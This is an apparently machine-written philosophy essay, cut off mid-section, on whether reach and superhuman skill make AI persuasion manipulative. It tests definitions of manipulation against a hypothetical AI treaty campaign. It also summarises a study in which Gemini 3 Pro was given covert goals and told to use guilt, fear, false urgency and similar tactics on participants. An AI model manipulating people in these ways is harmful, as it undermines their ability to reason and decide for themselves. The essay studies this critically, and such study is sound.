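# Whether Scale and Superhuman Skill Change the Moral Character of Persuasion

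## The question, and one campaign in four versions

The ethics of persuasion is the study of which ways of changing another person's mind are morally acceptable. Philosophers have usually treated giving reasons as the innocent case, in contrast to threats, lies and manipulation. Their stock examples are everyday ones, such as a doctor urging a patient to take a drug, an advertiser praising a car, or a politician trying to win over a crowd. In such cases the persuader has limited time, and the listener can usually tell roughly what the persuader is trying to do.

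Conversational AI has loosened the limits on both a persuader's reach and a persuader's skill. Effort and opportunity hold human persuaders back, as *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) points out, whereas an AI system can argue continuously and with vast audiences at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems changed political attitudes more than elite debaters did. Some people now argue that a technique acceptable from a human advocate becomes manipulative when it reaches a whole population, or when the persuader is far more capable than the listener. Others reply that the ethics of a technique depend only on how it works on the listener.

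The dispute involves two quantities, scale and the skill gap. Scale is the number of people one persuader reaches, with the technique held fixed. The skill gap is the difference between the persuader's ability to make a case and the listener's ability to assess it. Writers often treat the two as one. For example, *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adopts Luciano Floridi's word "hypersuasion" for influence that is both overpowering and cheap to deploy at scale. Overpowering influence on one person would be troubling even if it were expensive, and cheap influence on millions might be troubling even if each of them could easily resist it. To see which quantity raises the moral concern, it helps to have an example in which each can change alone.

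### The campaign

Imagine a campaign for an international treaty to halt dangerous AI development. It consists of one-on-one text conversations of about 14 minutes, the median length in the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. The persuader says openly what the campaign wants. Every factual statement is true, including those about what the treaty would forbid and what researchers have warned about. Towards the end, the persuader also appeals to emotion by asking the listener to imagine the world his children will live in if the warnings prove right. Like most advocates, the persuader does not volunteer the best arguments against the treaty, but answers truthfully when a listener raises one. The listener can object or leave at any time.

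The campaign comes in four versions.

| Version | Persuader | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| A | A human advocate | A few hundred |
| B | A persuader of the same skill | 50 million |
| C | A far more skilled AI | One |
| D | The same AI as in version C | 50 million |

Version A is ordinary politics. Its 300 conversations of 14 minutes each take 70 hours, which one committed volunteer could manage in a couple of weeks. Version B reaches 50 million listeners, which would take nearly 12 million hours, or roughly 6,000 years of full-time work, so its persuader cannot be one person. It is easiest to think of it as software that argues exactly as well as the advocate in version A.

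Version C has fewer listeners than version A, so scale can't explain whatever seems wrong with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) illustrates the skill gap with an intelligent adult who convinces a child to act against the child's own interest. This analogy combines greater skill with a harmful goal, but an adult can also persuade a child to go to the dentist. Version C is a fairer test of skill on its own because it leaves open whether the treaty would be good for the listener.

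Version D is the one most people have in mind when they worry about AI persuasion, and its effects may be larger than we would expect from versions B and C separately. Suppose the human-level persuader wins over one listener in twenty and the AI wins over one in ten. In version C, the extra skill raises the chance of changing one person's mind from 5 to 10 per cent. With 50 million listeners, the same extra skill produces another 2.5 million supporters, perhaps enough to carry a referendum. An objection about political outcomes could therefore be strong against version D but have no force against version C.

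Tailoring also has to stay constant. It means choosing different reasons for different listeners according to what will move each of them. Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that choosing who sees which arguments can mislead an audience even when the communicator uses only rational persuasion. If the AI tailored its case and the human advocate did not, a difference in verdict might come from the tailoring. So in all four versions the persuader draws on the same stock of reasons and has no profile of the listener, though it does answer what he says.

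### Rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The usual name for the innocent kind of influence is rational persuasion, and the philosophers Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, give an unusually exact account of it. On their account, a persuader rationally persuades a listener to adopt an attitude if four conditions hold:

1. The persuader brings it about that the listener adopts the attitude.
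2. The persuader does this only by giving the listener reasons for it.
3. The listener adopts the attitude because he recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. The persuader intends all of the above.

In the second condition, Mitchell and Douglas use "reason" to mean a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so a person who gets someone to drink poison by calling it water has given no reason to drink it. They also count only explicit statements. A film about smoking with split-second images of damaged lungs spliced into it would fail, although the damage is real. The third condition excludes changes of mind that happen by accident. In their example, a caller urges a woman to replace her phone because it is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices during the call how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone, so the caller has changed her mind without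 rationally persuading her.

A mass campaign can meet the fourth condition even though the persuader in version B has never heard of most of the listeners. Mitchell and Douglas hold that someone who sets out to persuade a group thereby intends to persuade each member of it. Whether an AI system has intentions of its own is controversial, but in versions C and D the intentions of the people who run the campaign can satisfy the condition. None of the four conditions refers to the number of listeners or the persuader's ability, so if the factual part of the campaign counts as rational persuasion in version A, it counts in the other three as well.

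Coercion attaches a penalty to one of a person's options, heavy enough that nobody could reasonably expect the person to choose it. In a sense the threatened punishment is a reason to comply, but Mitchell and Douglas exclude threats and bribes because the influencer has created the reason in order to produce the attitude. The treaty campaign would become coercive if the advocate mentioned that the listener's employer would learn how he voted. None of the four versions contains such a threat, and adding listeners or skill does not introduce one.

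Manipulation is influence that is neither coercion nor plain reason-giving and that people usually find objectionable, though philosophers dispute its exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists as examples guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, and stirring up an emotion that makes a choice seem more appropriate than it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many ethicists regard manipulative content as intrinsically harmful because they think manipulated people are not in control of their own behaviour.

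The campaign's emotional appeal falls in this disputed area. Inviting people to picture their children's future is probably too indirect to meet Mitchell and Douglas's strict test. That alone does not make it manipulative, because they offer their conditions as sufficient for rational persuasion and leave open whether other influences qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which are not obviously manipulative even when they tell the viewer nothing new. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave, offers a workable rule of thumb: appeals to emotion are legitimate if they are accurate and relevant. By that rule, the treaty campaign's appeal is acceptable as long as it does not evoke more danger than the evidence supports.

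### What a finding of wrongness would settle

A supporter of the treaty may ask why it matters how campaigners behave if AI development really threatens everyone. The answer depends on what kind of wrong is at issue.

The encyclopedia's test case is a captured terrorist, Tonya, who has hidden a bomb in a city and plans to keep its location secret until it explodes. Irving, an FBI interrogator, manipulates her into revealing it. If manipulation were absolutely wrong, Irving would have acted wrongly however many people the bomb would have killed, and few philosophers accept that. A more moderate view is that manipulation is pro tanto wrong, meaning there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh that reason. In this case, the lives in the city outweigh it. On a third view, manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning there is a presumption against it that some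 situations cancel altogether.

The last two views both permit what Irving does, and they differ in practice only if he could learn the location just as surely by honest means. In that case, he has a moral reason to prefer the honest method if his manipulation is pro tanto wrong, but if the situation has cancelled the presumption, he has no such reason and may use either.

For the treaty, this means that showing version D wrongs its listeners would not show that nobody should run it, because an emergency might outweigh the wrong. The wrong would remain, however, so a campaign that could win by cleaner means would still have reason to use them. The campaigner's justification is also somewhat weaker than Irving's. Irving knows that there is a bomb, and Tonya planted it. The 50 million listeners are not responsible for any emergency, and its existence is part of what the persuader is trying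 to convince them of.

### Three claims that often run together

People who object to scale or skill in persuasion may think that it makes a technique manipulative (the manipulation claim), that it makes the technique wrong in some other way (the separate-wrong claim), or only that it makes an existing wrong worse (the aggravation claim). Each claim can be true of skill and false of scale, or the reverse.

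The closest scholarly argument to the manipulation claim is in the philosopher Tarsney's *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). He starts from mild deceptions that people tolerate, such as a lawyer professing confidence in a client's innocence without feeling any, or a carmaker advertising a safety award without mentioning that a competitor won a better one. Tarsney explains that the damage stays manageable because people expect these things and adjust for them, and because human abilities are roughly equal, which limits how far anyone can exploit such deceptions. AI systems upset this balance in two separate ways, through the quantity of what they can produce and through its quality. He concludes that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards, and that we should be willing to extend the words "deception" and "manipulation" to AI behaviour we would not describe that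 way in a human.

Tarsney's proposal is about which standard to apply, and it doesn't show that skill or scale turns one kind of act into another. Under his test, an AI statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. The test doesn't depend on how many people hear the statement. Scale gives him a reason to want a strict standard, but a statement that passes the test with one listener would pass it with each of 50 million similar listeners.

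The claim that scale or skill adds a separate wrong is compatible with a narrow definition of manipulation. Anthropic defines manipulation by its method, as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency. It raises scale as a distinct concern because Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. Skill can also be objected to on grounds other than manipulation. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* concerns the damage that extremely persuasive and not reliably truthful systems could do to human knowledge, which would matter whether or not the persuasion counted as manipulative.

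Mitchell and Douglas defend a version of the aggravation claim for the internet. They argue that its features can make wrongful persuasion more likely, make it worse, or help it reach more people. This is the easiest of the claims to accept, since a lie told to 50 million people is worse than the same lie told to three hundred, and a gifted liar does more harm than a clumsy one. But the claim applies only to persuasion that is already wrong. If the advocate in version A wrongs none of her listeners, there is no wrong for additional conversations to aggravate.

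The claims also imply different remedies. If the AI's skill makes its technique manipulative, the campaign should change what it says to each listener. If the problem is that one persuader has gained too much influence over a vote, giving the treaty's opponents equal reach might help, but gentler wording will not.

### The argument under test

The manipulation claim is the boldest of these, and it can be set out as an argument about the four versions:

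1. The human advocate in version A does not manipulate her listeners.
2. Versions B, C and D use the same technique as version A.
3. That technique is acceptable in version A only because the advocate reaches few people and her listeners can roughly match her in argument.
4. Version B removes the limit on reach, version C removes the rough match, and version D removes both.
5. A technique becomes manipulative when the conditions that made it acceptable no longer hold.
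6. Therefore the technique is manipulative in versions B, C and D.

According to the main rival, the mechanism-only view, whether a technique is manipulative depends only on how it produces its effect in the listener's mind. Someone who holds this view can accept premises 1 and 2 and draw the opposite conclusion, that the verdict must be the same in every version if the same thing happens in each listener's mind.

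She can also question premise 2 where skill is concerned. If the AI persuades a listener whom the human advocate would have failed to persuade, something in the conversation must have been different. Perhaps the AI explained something more clearly or had the relevant fact to hand, which is better reason-giving. Or perhaps it sensed what the listener was afraid of and pressed on that, in which case version C might well be manipulative, but so would a human advocate who did the same. This doubt doesn't arise for version B, where each conversation is by stipulation no better than the advocate's own.

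Premise 5 looks the weakest, because conduct can become unacceptable without becoming a different kind of conduct. Practising the trumpet is fine in an empty field and wrong in a hospital ward at night, but it isn't dishonest in either place. Premise 5 would be more plausible if it said only that the technique becomes wrong in some respect, but then the argument would establish the separate-wrong claim without showing that the technique becomes manipulative.

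Premise 3 is partly a claim about why people accept ordinary advocacy. Tarsney's appeal to parity explains why they tolerate mild deception, but the treaty campaign states its facts truthfully and its purpose openly. People may accept honest reason-giving for quite different reasons, for instance because it lets listeners make up their own minds. If so, the premise could fail for the campaign's facts and still hold for its emotional appeal, where listeners depend more on being able to notice when the persuader is overdoing it.

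## Definitions of manipulation, and the view that only the mechanism counts

The mechanism-only view rests on a short argument:

1. Whether an influence is manipulative depends only on how it works on the listener (the listener premise).
2. A technique works in the same way whoever uses it and however many people it reaches (the sameness premise).
3. Therefore neither scale nor skill can make a technique manipulative.

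The view fits the clearest cases. Suppose subliminal advertising worked as well as people imagine, so that a message flashed on a screen made viewers buy a drink without any thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as clearly manipulation, though it adds that the real power of such tactics is almost certainly wildly exaggerated. The message would be manipulative even if only one person saw it, and however skilled the advertiser was. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls manipulation "dyadic", because it succeeds or fails in an exchange between two parties.

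This view also lets us judge whether someone was manipulated without counting how many other people the persuader reached. The first listener in version B of the treaty campaign has the same conversation as the first listener in version A. If reach could make the technique manipulative, the listener in version B would become a victim of manipulation weeks later, once the campaign had reached enough other people, although nothing more had happened to him. He could not discover this by going over the conversation, and the persuader could not have known it at the time.

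When applied to skill, the view is attractive because it does not penalise people for arguing well. The human advocate might practise for a month and find a much clearer way to explain how inspectors would verify the treaty. If skill itself made persuasion manipulative, she would now be closer to manipulating her listeners than a muddled colleague with the same facts, and she would have a moral reason to explain things badly. Teaching and medicine would also be suspect, since both depend on one party knowing more than the other.

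These are good reasons to want the conclusion, but whether the premises are true depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have offered at least seven relevant definitions.

### Hidden influence, mistakes and pressure

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, an influence is hidden if people are not consciously aware of it and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. A surgeon who wants a patient to accept an operation might mention its 90 per cent survival rate but not its 10 per cent fatality rate. The two figures are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate.

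The number of patients doesn't affect how well the framing is hidden from each of them, but the skill gap matters because of the word "easily". A statistician will convert a survival rate into a fatality rate without effort, while a frightened patient may never think of it, so the same sentence can be a hidden influence on the patient but not on the statistician. A subtler surgeon could hide the framing from the statistician too.

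The main objection to this definition is that guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are easy to notice, yet people still call them manipulative. Some theorists therefore say that the manipulator hides the intention. But this still doesn't cover a teenager's nagging for a new phone, where the intention is obvious. It would also mean that none of the four versions of the treaty campaign is manipulative, since the persuader states the campaign's aim at the start.

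Robert Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) deals with everyday tactics of this kind, such as flattery, gaslighting and emotional blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his Mistake Account as the view that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation, or an akratic choice (one made against one's own better judgement). Suppose the treaty campaigner thinks there is a one in twenty chance of catastrophe but gets a listener to feel that it is practically certain. The listener's fear is then out of proportion to the danger, and the campaigner has manipulated him.

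Noggle's criterion, according to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025), is whether the persuader is trying to improve or degrade the listener's position as a decision-maker. Neither scale nor skill is part of this account. A skilled persuader can induce more mistakes than a clumsy one, but she can also correct more of them, for instance by noticing that a listener has misread a statistic.

Cohen doubts that manipulation requires the listener to make a mistake. In one of his examples, a beggar watches a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop and only then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, his hand is already in his pocket, and his children are watching. He gives. The gift fits his values, but Cohen still thinks the beggar has manipulated him by reading him so well. Not everyone will agree, since the father would probably stand by the gift the next day.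 But if Cohen is right, an unusual ability to read people can contribute to manipulation even when the listener gets nothing wrong, and version C's persuader may well have that ability.

A different tradition treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who is not convinced that he needs a drug but takes it because his physician has made clear that a refusal would upset her. If the physician treats a thousand patients this way, each feels the same pressure, so scale makes no difference to whether she manipulates any one of them. When a campaigner says "nearly everyone on your street has signed", the added pressure comes from a new message about the campaign's reach, not from the reach itself, and the treaty campaign contains no such message.

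Skill matters a little in the pressure account. Faden and her co-authors stress the physician's authority and the awkwardness of resisting the physician, and superior knowledge is one source of authority. A listener who cannot answer an AI's case may feel foolish for holding out against it. But how hard an influence is to resist is a poor guide to what kind of influence it is. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes with a rich eccentric who offers him a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, yet people regard the threat, not the offer, as coercive. Similarly, even if almost nobody could resist an AI's arguments, that would not show that the arguments were manipulative.

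### The persuader's attitude

Moti Gorin's definition moves attention from the listener to the persuader. He holds that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. As Cohen reports the definition, a persuader manipulates someone into doing a thing by influencing him deliberately and without coercion, where one of these also holds:

1. The persuader believes that he lacks sufficient reason to do it.
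2. The persuader believes that he has sufficient reason, but is not motivated by it.
3. The persuader is motivated by his sufficient reason, but deliberately leads him to act on some other reason.
4. The persuader uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as background music chosen for its effect on him.

Gorin supports the conditions about motive with the story of Jacques, who believes in God and is sure that without God he would have no reason to go on living. His cousin James stands to inherit Jacques's money. James collects the most powerful arguments he can find against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, who thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Gorin holds, and Cohen agrees, that James manipulated Jacques even though nothing interfered with Jacques's reasoning.

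A philosophy tutor could have taken Jacques through the same arguments out of honest interest in the subject. The same thing would have happened in Jacques's mind, but the tutor would not have manipulated him. If that is right, the listener premise is false as it stands. In the treaty campaign, a volunteer who believes in the treaty could use the same words as a consultant who privately thinks it useless and works for the fee, and only the consultant would manipulate listeners. But Gorin's conditions contain nothing about how many people the consultant talks to or how well he argues.

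Michael Klenk argues that manipulation doesn't require a bad motive. On his account, a manipulator is careless about whether his method of influence reveals to the listener any reasons for doing what he wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that fits this account, in which an algorithm tries out many versions of a digital platform and keeps whichever ones produce more of some target behaviour, such as voting for a particular candidate. Nobody intends to mislead the users, but the versions are kept without anyone checking how they work. In *The Ethics of Generative AI*, Klenk points out that even persuasion towards healthier behaviour or better learning may use manipulative means.

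This sort of carelessness is possible at any scale, and a man who tries out chat-up lines and keeps the ones that work may be guilty of it, but a large campaign makes it far more practical. By the usual statistical standards, it takes around 8,000 conversations with each of two wordings to tell one that persuades 6 per cent of listeners from one that persuades 5 per cent. The advocate in version A talks to a few hundred people, so she has to rely on her own judgement of what makes a good argument. An operator with 50 million conversations could test thousands of wordings and use the most effective ones without ever reading them. Version B involves no such testing, since it holds the technique fixed, but the operator of a real campaign that size would clearly be tempted to start.

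Of the seven accounts, Marcia Baron's comes closest to mentioning scale. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in trying to influence other people, and the excess can lie in how much one does it, how, when, to whom and for what ends. The opposite vice is failing to influence people when one should, for example by letting a drunk guest drive home. An activist who lobbies her relatives at every family dinner has the vice of excess. Someone who sets out to change 50 million minds might have it too, although this stretches an idea that Baron illustrates with examples from private life. Because excess can depend on how one influences people and who they are, her account is also compatible with the view that a very able persuader should show more restraint with people who cannot keep up.

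Influence can be excessive without being manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who keeps offering rational arguments to someone who has every right to decide for himself and has said that he doesn't want to hear them. That is too much influence, but it does not look like manipulation. An enormous treaty campaign might be overbearing in the same way. Baron's account would then support the claim that scale adds a separate wrong, but not the claim that scale makes persuasion manipulative.

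### Manipulation without a definition

Cohen finds counterexamples to most of these definitions and comes to suspect that no definition is adequate. He shows, for instance, that much can depend on who starts a conversation. David tells Dina, truthfully, that a party will be full of useful contacts, while privately hoping that she will bring a friend he is keen on. His hope would seem irrelevant if Dina had asked for his opinion, but it looks manipulative if he seeks her out to tell her, knowing that she is interested in him. Gorin's four conditions don't explain the difference.

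Cohen's alternative is a cluster concept, which is a concept with many criteria, none of them necessary. The more of them a case meets, the more typical an instance it is. Cohen's chapter *Manipulation* (2025) lists ten criteria for manipulation:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
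- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- acting for the influencer's own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- a low baseline expectation of influence, meaning that the situation gave the target little cause to expect it

The number of people reached is not on the list. Skill is not listed explicitly, but a more capable persuader will usually be better at understanding how someone thinks, finding their vulnerabilities and concealing how the influence works.

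The last criterion bears on both scale and skill. A customer in a car showroom expects sales talk and is on guard against it. If an old friend uses the same lines over dinner and turns out to be on commission, the customer has better grounds for complaint. The first people to meet a persuader far better than any human would be equally off guard, since nothing in their experience would have prepared them. After a few years of mass AI campaigns, everyone would expect them, so by this criterion the influence would become less manipulative as it spread, which is the opposite of what critics of scale maintain.

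One part of Cohen's theory does favour those critics. Cohen's *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (2025) argues that people call an influence manipulation when they see it as operating a person like a machine, and that they may begin to see it that way once gradual changes in its features pass some threshold. A difference of degree could therefore turn acceptable persuasion into manipulation, as the argument about the four versions requires. For example, a campaign manager who thinks of 50 million voters as a conversion rate is easy to see as operating them like machines.

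Cohen, by contrast, thinks manipulation requires some insight into the particular mind it targets. He gives the example of a grumpy man who falsely tells a passer-by that he doesn't know where the market is, just to be rid of him. The man has lied, but in Cohen's view he hasn't manipulated anyone, because he took no interest in how the passer-by's mind works. Reaching more people doesn't give a persuader more insight into any of them. Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad, since much of it merely smooths social life. On his view, then, showing that a kind of persuasion is manipulative would not be enough to show that it is wrong.

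| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Does scale appear? | Does the skill gap appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | The target could not easily notice how it works | No | Yes, in the word "easily" |
| Noggle | It induces a mistake | No | No, though skill makes mistakes easier to induce |
| Faden, Beauchamp and King | It exerts pressure short of coercion | No | Slightly, as a source of authority |
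| Gorin | It deliberately fails to track reasons | No | No |
| Klenk | The persuader does not care whether it reveals reasons | No, though scale makes blind testing practical | No |
| Baron | It is an excess in seeking to influence others | Possibly, in "how much" and "to whom" | Possibly, in "how" and "to whom" |
| Cohen | It meets enough of ten criteria | Not by name, and wide use makes it more expected | Indirectly, through several criteria |

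### How the two premises fare

The listener premise conflicts with Gorin, Klenk and Baron, all of whom look at the persuader's attitude. It also conflicts with the early form of Noggle's account in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), which counts a mental state as faulty if the persuader regards it as faulty. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) is named after this feature. Someone drawn to the mechanism-only view can amend the premise without losing much, by saying that whether an influence manipulates a listener depends on both how it works on him and the persuader's attitude towards him. The amended premise still excludes scale, because a persuader can have the same honest or cynical attitude towards one person as towards 50 million.

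The amendment is hard to apply when the persuader is software, since it is unclear whether an algorithm has attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One could drop the requirement of intent, accept that algorithms never manipulate, say that they manipulate only in a looser sense, or trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care. The original premise avoids the problem because it depends only on what happens in the listener's mind, which is the same whether or not the persuader has a mind. This is an advantage in judging versions C and D, but the premise has the drawback of treating James and the honest tutor alike.

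The sameness premise is more seriously flawed, because "technique" can mean either a recipe, such as "end by asking the listener to imagine his children's future", or the process by which the persuader changes the listener's mind. If it means a recipe, the premise is false for skill. Cohen describes someone who presents a valid formal proof, expecting the other person to fail to follow it, be too embarrassed to admit this even to himself, and end up confused. Showing the same proof to a mathematician would be rational persuasion. If "technique" means the process in the listener's mind, the premise is true but trivial, and we can no longer assume that the AI in version C uses the same technique as the human advocate.

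The treaty campaign's emotional appeal shows how this could happen. When the volunteer reaches it, her voice drops, and the listener thinks "here comes the emotional part" and discounts it a little. The AI follows the same recipe, but it brings in the children's future as the natural answer to a question he has just asked, and he doesn't notice the appeal. By Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition, only the AI's appeal was hidden. So even on the mechanism-only view, skill can make an acceptable recipe manipulative, because it can change the mechanism.

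Greater skill need not make persuasion manipulative. A teacher who goes through Cohen's proof line by line until her pupil can reconstruct it uses far more skill than someone who only wants to confuse a listener, and she manipulates no one. Not every effect that a listener fails to notice counts as hidden influence, either. He may not realise that short sentences are helping him follow an explanation, but he is aware of the reasons it gives him, and those reasons change his mind. An AI that persuades him in this way does not manipulate him, though giving someone reasons can wrong him in other ways. Experiments are needed to determine whether highly skilled persuaders succeed through better reasons or through effects that people cannot detect.

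The sameness premise does hold for scale, because the conversations in version B match the advocate's by stipulation. Whether the persuader has manipulated any one listener would depend on the number of listeners only under a generous reading of Baron or of Cohen's threshold.

### Gibert's challenge

Gibert (2023), in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, questions the assumption made so far that it matters morally whether an influence counts as manipulation. She observes that most philosophers explain the wrong of manipulation in non-moral terms, for example by saying that it makes the target's reasoning worse. On her Reductive View, manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it infringes another of the target's rights, specifically a right against interference.

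Her case rests on examples of people who make others reason worse without seeming to wrong them, several of them from Parmer's *Manipulation in Work and Play* (2024). A saleswoman shows a customer the suits before the ties, so that the ties seem cheap by comparison. A lawyer picks an expert witness who is a charming family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to goad him into taking foolish risks. If these people do nothing wrong, worsening someone's reasoning cannot be what makes manipulation wrong.

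Under the Reductive View, the question about the treaty campaign is which of the listener's rights it infringes, not whether it is manipulative. The view concerns only influence that works by some means other than giving further reasons, so it does not apply to the factual part of the campaign. The emotional appeal might infringe a right not to be misled if it made the danger seem greater than the evidence supports. Each listener would hold that right individually, so an audience of millions would mean more infringements but not more serious ones. A very skilled persuader could infringe the right more easily, even by saying only true things.

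Gibert discusses a case of that kind, in which Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert argues that this is wrong because Tom has a right not to be misled. Parmer objects that this is ad hoc, because she has no general theory of which rights against interference people have, and any such theory would awkwardly have to forbid Molly to mislead Tom while allowing people to manipulate each other. He also disputes the examples from work and play. Tactics in court and in negotiation are morally controversial, and where they are acceptable, the reason may be the conventions of a competition. Unlike a basketball player, most of the 50 million people whom the treaty campaign contacts have not entered a contest in which opponents try to unsettle one another.

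Massimo Renzo has also criticised Gibert's view, and his own account of manipulation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, directly opposes hers. He holds that a manipulator takes over the target's capacity to respond to reasons and turns it against itself to serve the manipulator's ends. On this account, manipulation is a way of using a person, and its wrongness does not depend on any further right.

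Renzo applies the account even to manipulation for the target's own good. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. On Renzo's account, Irving is still imposing an end on her, even though it is one she had wanted. This explains why "you manipulated me" sounds like a complete complaint and people do not feel obliged to name a second right that the manipulator infringed, which Gibert's view struggles to explain. The disagreement matters a good deal for the theory of manipulation but hardly at all for scale, because on both views the wrong is something a persuader does to one person at a time.

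### The mechanism-based approach to AI

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have developed a method for assessing AI by the mechanisms it uses to persuade. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines mechanisms as the psychological processes that explain how persuasion works. It calls an AI system's output rationally persuasive if the output is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. An output is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making.

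These definitions avoid the problem of machine intentions by describing what an output is likely to do. They can account for the skill gap, since what is likely to subvert someone's decision-making depends on how well that person can defend himself. They don't refer to the number of users. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about health and shame a client about his body in the same session, and an AI's output can also combine the two.

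They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the interference with a person's reasoning itself, and it occurs even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm is any harm that follows from the change of mind. Honest persuasion can cause it too, for example when someone takes good advice to cook a child a nutritious meal and neither party knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

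The researchers argue that generative AI brings a new kind of risk because it can adjust its strategy to each reply, work in small and sometimes unnoticeable steps over a long interaction, and hold far more conversations than any human could review. The first two abilities make hidden influence easier, so they are relevant to whether the AI manipulates a given user. The volume of conversations makes manipulation harder to catch, which is why the researchers recommend precaution, but it does not make any single conversation more manipulative.

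Akbulut and colleagues tested the approach on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. The model argued for a position on public policy, an investment or a health supplement. The researchers gave it a covert goal in two conditions. In one, they told it to use manipulative tactics, and in the other, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A control group read one-sided information cards. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3 per cent of responses when the researchers asked for manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when they did not.

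In the policy conversations, both versions of the AI changed more minds than the cards did, but the version with over three times as many manipulative responses was not detectably more persuasive than the other. The extra tactics did strengthen more participants' existing beliefs about investments and lead more participants to switch their preferred supplement.

On the mechanism-only view, the policy result shows that a transcript alone cannot establish whether participants were manipulated. A transcript records the persuader's techniques, but the view judges persuasion by the process in the listener's mind. Participants may have ignored the guilt and urgency and responded to the arguments, or a mechanism outside the eight cues may have moved them. Identifying an appeal to fear does not establish manipulation either, because a fear that fits the facts may improve someone's judgement.

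Akbulut and colleagues consider scale when they discuss outcome harms. They argue for measuring small effects on individuals partly because low-level harm to each person may add up to large-scale harm to society.

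## Arguments that superior skill can wrong a listener who is given reasons

Suppose the AI in version C of the treaty campaign uses only reasons to change the mind of a listener whom the human advocate would have failed to move, and the listener weighs only relevant facts. Most definitions wouldn't count this as manipulation, but it might still wrong him. Mitchell and Douglas think philosophers have been too quick to assume that an honest exchange of reasons is always innocent.

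Their method is to collect the explanations that philosophers have given of why coercion, deception, manipulation and similar influences are wrong, and then to look for cases of rational persuasion that those explanations also fit. They find five features that plausibly make an influence pro tanto wrong:

- It interferes with the listener's autonomy, meaning his capacity to decide for himself.
- It induces him to make a mistake.
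- It treats him as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It harms him.
- The person exerting it lacks the standing to influence him in that way.

Skill is not on the list, but it could still produce one of these features. Superior skill creates a wrong when the wrong would disappear if the persuader and listener were equally able. If an equally able persuader could commit the same wrong with more effort or luck, superior skill only makes the wrong easier to commit.

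"Skill" also covers several differences between a very capable AI and an ordinary listener, and they don't all matter to the same arguments.

| Difference | In version C | A human pair with the same difference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The AI knows far more about treaties and AI development | Doctor and patient |
| Reasoning | It quickly finds arguments that he would need weeks to find | Mathematician and pupil |
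| Insight | It can predict how he will respond to what it says | Experienced negotiator and first-time seller |
| Stamina | It does not tire, lose its temper or need to be elsewhere | Fresh salesman and exhausted customer |
| Openness | He may change his mind, but the campaign has fixed its conclusion | Canvasser with a script and householder |

People easily mistake a lack of openness for superior skill, although openness is not an ability. All five differences are common among people, who rarely object to the differences themselves.

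### Persuading someone when it is not one's place

In Mitchell and Douglas's example, Bertha has just discovered that she is pregnant. She did not plan it and doesn't feel ready, but she has always wanted children and has some moral qualms about abortion. Her acquaintance Alice hears the news. Bertha has not asked for Alice's opinion, but Alice has a firm one about what Bertha should do, and good reasons for it that Bertha would find convincing.

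Alice may lack standing because of her timing. If she speaks at once, Bertha has had no chance to think. If she waits until Bertha has made an appointment or told her partner, Alice is reopening a decision Bertha has already made. The relationship matters too, since a close friend could properly say things an acquaintance could not. Mitchell and Douglas admit that these boundaries are vague, and add that Alice does better if she offers suggestions and makes clear that the choice is Bertha's.

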